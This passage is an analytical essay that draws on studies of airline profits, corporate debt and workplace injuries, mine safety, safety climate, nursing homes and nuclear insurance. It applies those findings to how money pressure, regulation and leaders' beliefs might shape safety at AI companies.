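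In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level, according to Brigham Young University. An airline's chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent by which it missed or exceeded its profit goal. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to spend less on safety to reach it. An AI company that could narrowly meet a revenue goal by releasing a model before the end of the quarter would be in a similar position.

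High profits can also result from neglect. Among 952 for-profit nursing homes in California, the most profitable group had the most serious violations, according to Ronald and colleagues. A home can raise this year's profit by employing fewer nurses. Rose partly avoided this problem by using airlines' profits from the previous year, which they could spend on training and maintenance.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

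Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied a much larger sample of 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, a typical difference, injuries rose by 5.6 percent the following year. At the average workplace, that would be a rise from about 4.1 to 4.4 injuries per 100 workers. The result held when they compared each workplace with itself over time.

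Companies with badly run factories might both borrow more and injure more people, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans happened to be due.
- Rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash to spend on their other businesses.

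In all three cases, workplaces whose owners had more cash tended to have fewer injuries. A typical increase in cash flow would lower the injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. The three events affected different companies, so one hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results. However, the oil comparison includes only 19 affected companies. An earlier, smaller study found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but it did not measure injuries.

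Pressure from funders can affect safety, as can the amount of funding. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries rose after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more control. It attributes the rise to lenders' pressure to cut costs.

More money can make metal mines either safer or more dangerous, depending on where it comes from. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations increased substantially when world metal prices rose. At higher prices, every hour spent on safety cost a mine more in lost sales. But injuries fell when a mine's owner received extra cash without any change in the value of what the mine produced. The effect of higher prices was generally the stronger of the two. A donation to an AI company would be like the extra cash, while a surge in demand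 for its models would be like the higher metal price.

### Managers' commitment to safety

Psychologists have studied something close to belief by asking workers about "safety climate", meaning how they see their employer's safety policies and practices. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined the results of earlier studies and separated those that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before it. The order matters because an accident can change workers' opinion of their managers.

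Groups of workers who thought their managers were more committed to safety tended to have fewer injuries later. The correlation was −0.30 across ten samples with 431 groups in total, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in injuries. For safety climate as a whole, the correlation with later injuries was −0.24. Past injuries predicted safety climate slightly better, at −0.29, so injuries and climate probably affect each other.

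Workers' ratings of safety procedures did not reliably predict fewer injuries, though only four small samples tested this. If this also holds for AI companies, a long safety framework may be a poorer guide to safety than the opinions of the people who work under it. Surveying their staff could also reveal gaps between what leaders say in interviews and the budgets they approve.

However, commitment to safety is not quite the same as belief in the mission. A manager may be committed to preventing falls without any unusual opinion about how dangerous floors are. Workers may also judge commitment by what managers spend, in which case the correlation partly shows that safety effort reduces injuries, whatever the managers believe. Injury records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported.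 If employees of careless managers are more afraid to report injuries, the true correlation could be stronger than −0.30.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

These industries see harm often enough to learn from it. American workplaces had 2.5 million nonfatal injuries in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026). A manager who removes the guard from a machine may learn within months that it was a mistake. AI companies get similar feedback about everyday failures, but not about the catastrophes that worry their founders. Cohn and Wardlaw note that even serious workplace accidents are rare enough that the benefits of safety spending are hard to justify to investors. Investor pressure and lack of money should therefore harm work on catastrophic AI risks more than they harm ordinary workplace safety. Leaders' beliefs should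 also matter more, because there is no accident record to correct them.

Regulation is also stronger in the older industries. Government inspectors work permanently at some US nuclear plants, and their agency can shut down an unsafe plant. The first laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to assess risks and publish frameworks. Rose suggests that closer supervision of the largest airlines may explain why their safety depended less on profits. If so, legal form, money and belief could have more effect on what AI companies do, because those companies are less regulated. Regulation does not remove all the differences, though. For-profit nursing homes still have fewer staff, even though inspectors visit nursing homes.

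Insurance gives owners of nuclear plants a reason to care about one another's safety. In 2010 each US plant had to carry $375 million of private insurance. After an accident at any plant, all owners could also owe about $112 million for each of their reactors, or roughly $11.6 billion across the 104 reactors then operating. The industry had already set up its own inspection body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because operators realised that one accident could close every plant. The AI laws described earlier do not make developers insure against a catastrophe or pay for a competitor's. Without such costs, the profit motive should improve safety less in AI than it may have at nuclear plants.

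AI companies may also lose more than mines do by waiting. A mine that stops work for a week still has its ore, whereas a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor and have less money to train the next one. So the harm high prices did to safety in the mines could be worse in AI.

The most important difference is how much an owner loses when something goes wrong. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a typical increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1 percent lower market value, and an idle reactor earns nothing. A nursing home can give worse care and keep most of its income. AI developers face both situations. They lose business when failures hurt their own customers, much as a reactor's owner loses income during a shutdown. When failures hurt other people, their situation is closer to a nursing home's.

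Legal form and belief should therefore matter most for dangers that mainly threaten people who are not customers. A comparison of AI companies could miss much of this effect if it combines those dangers with ordinary product faults in one score.
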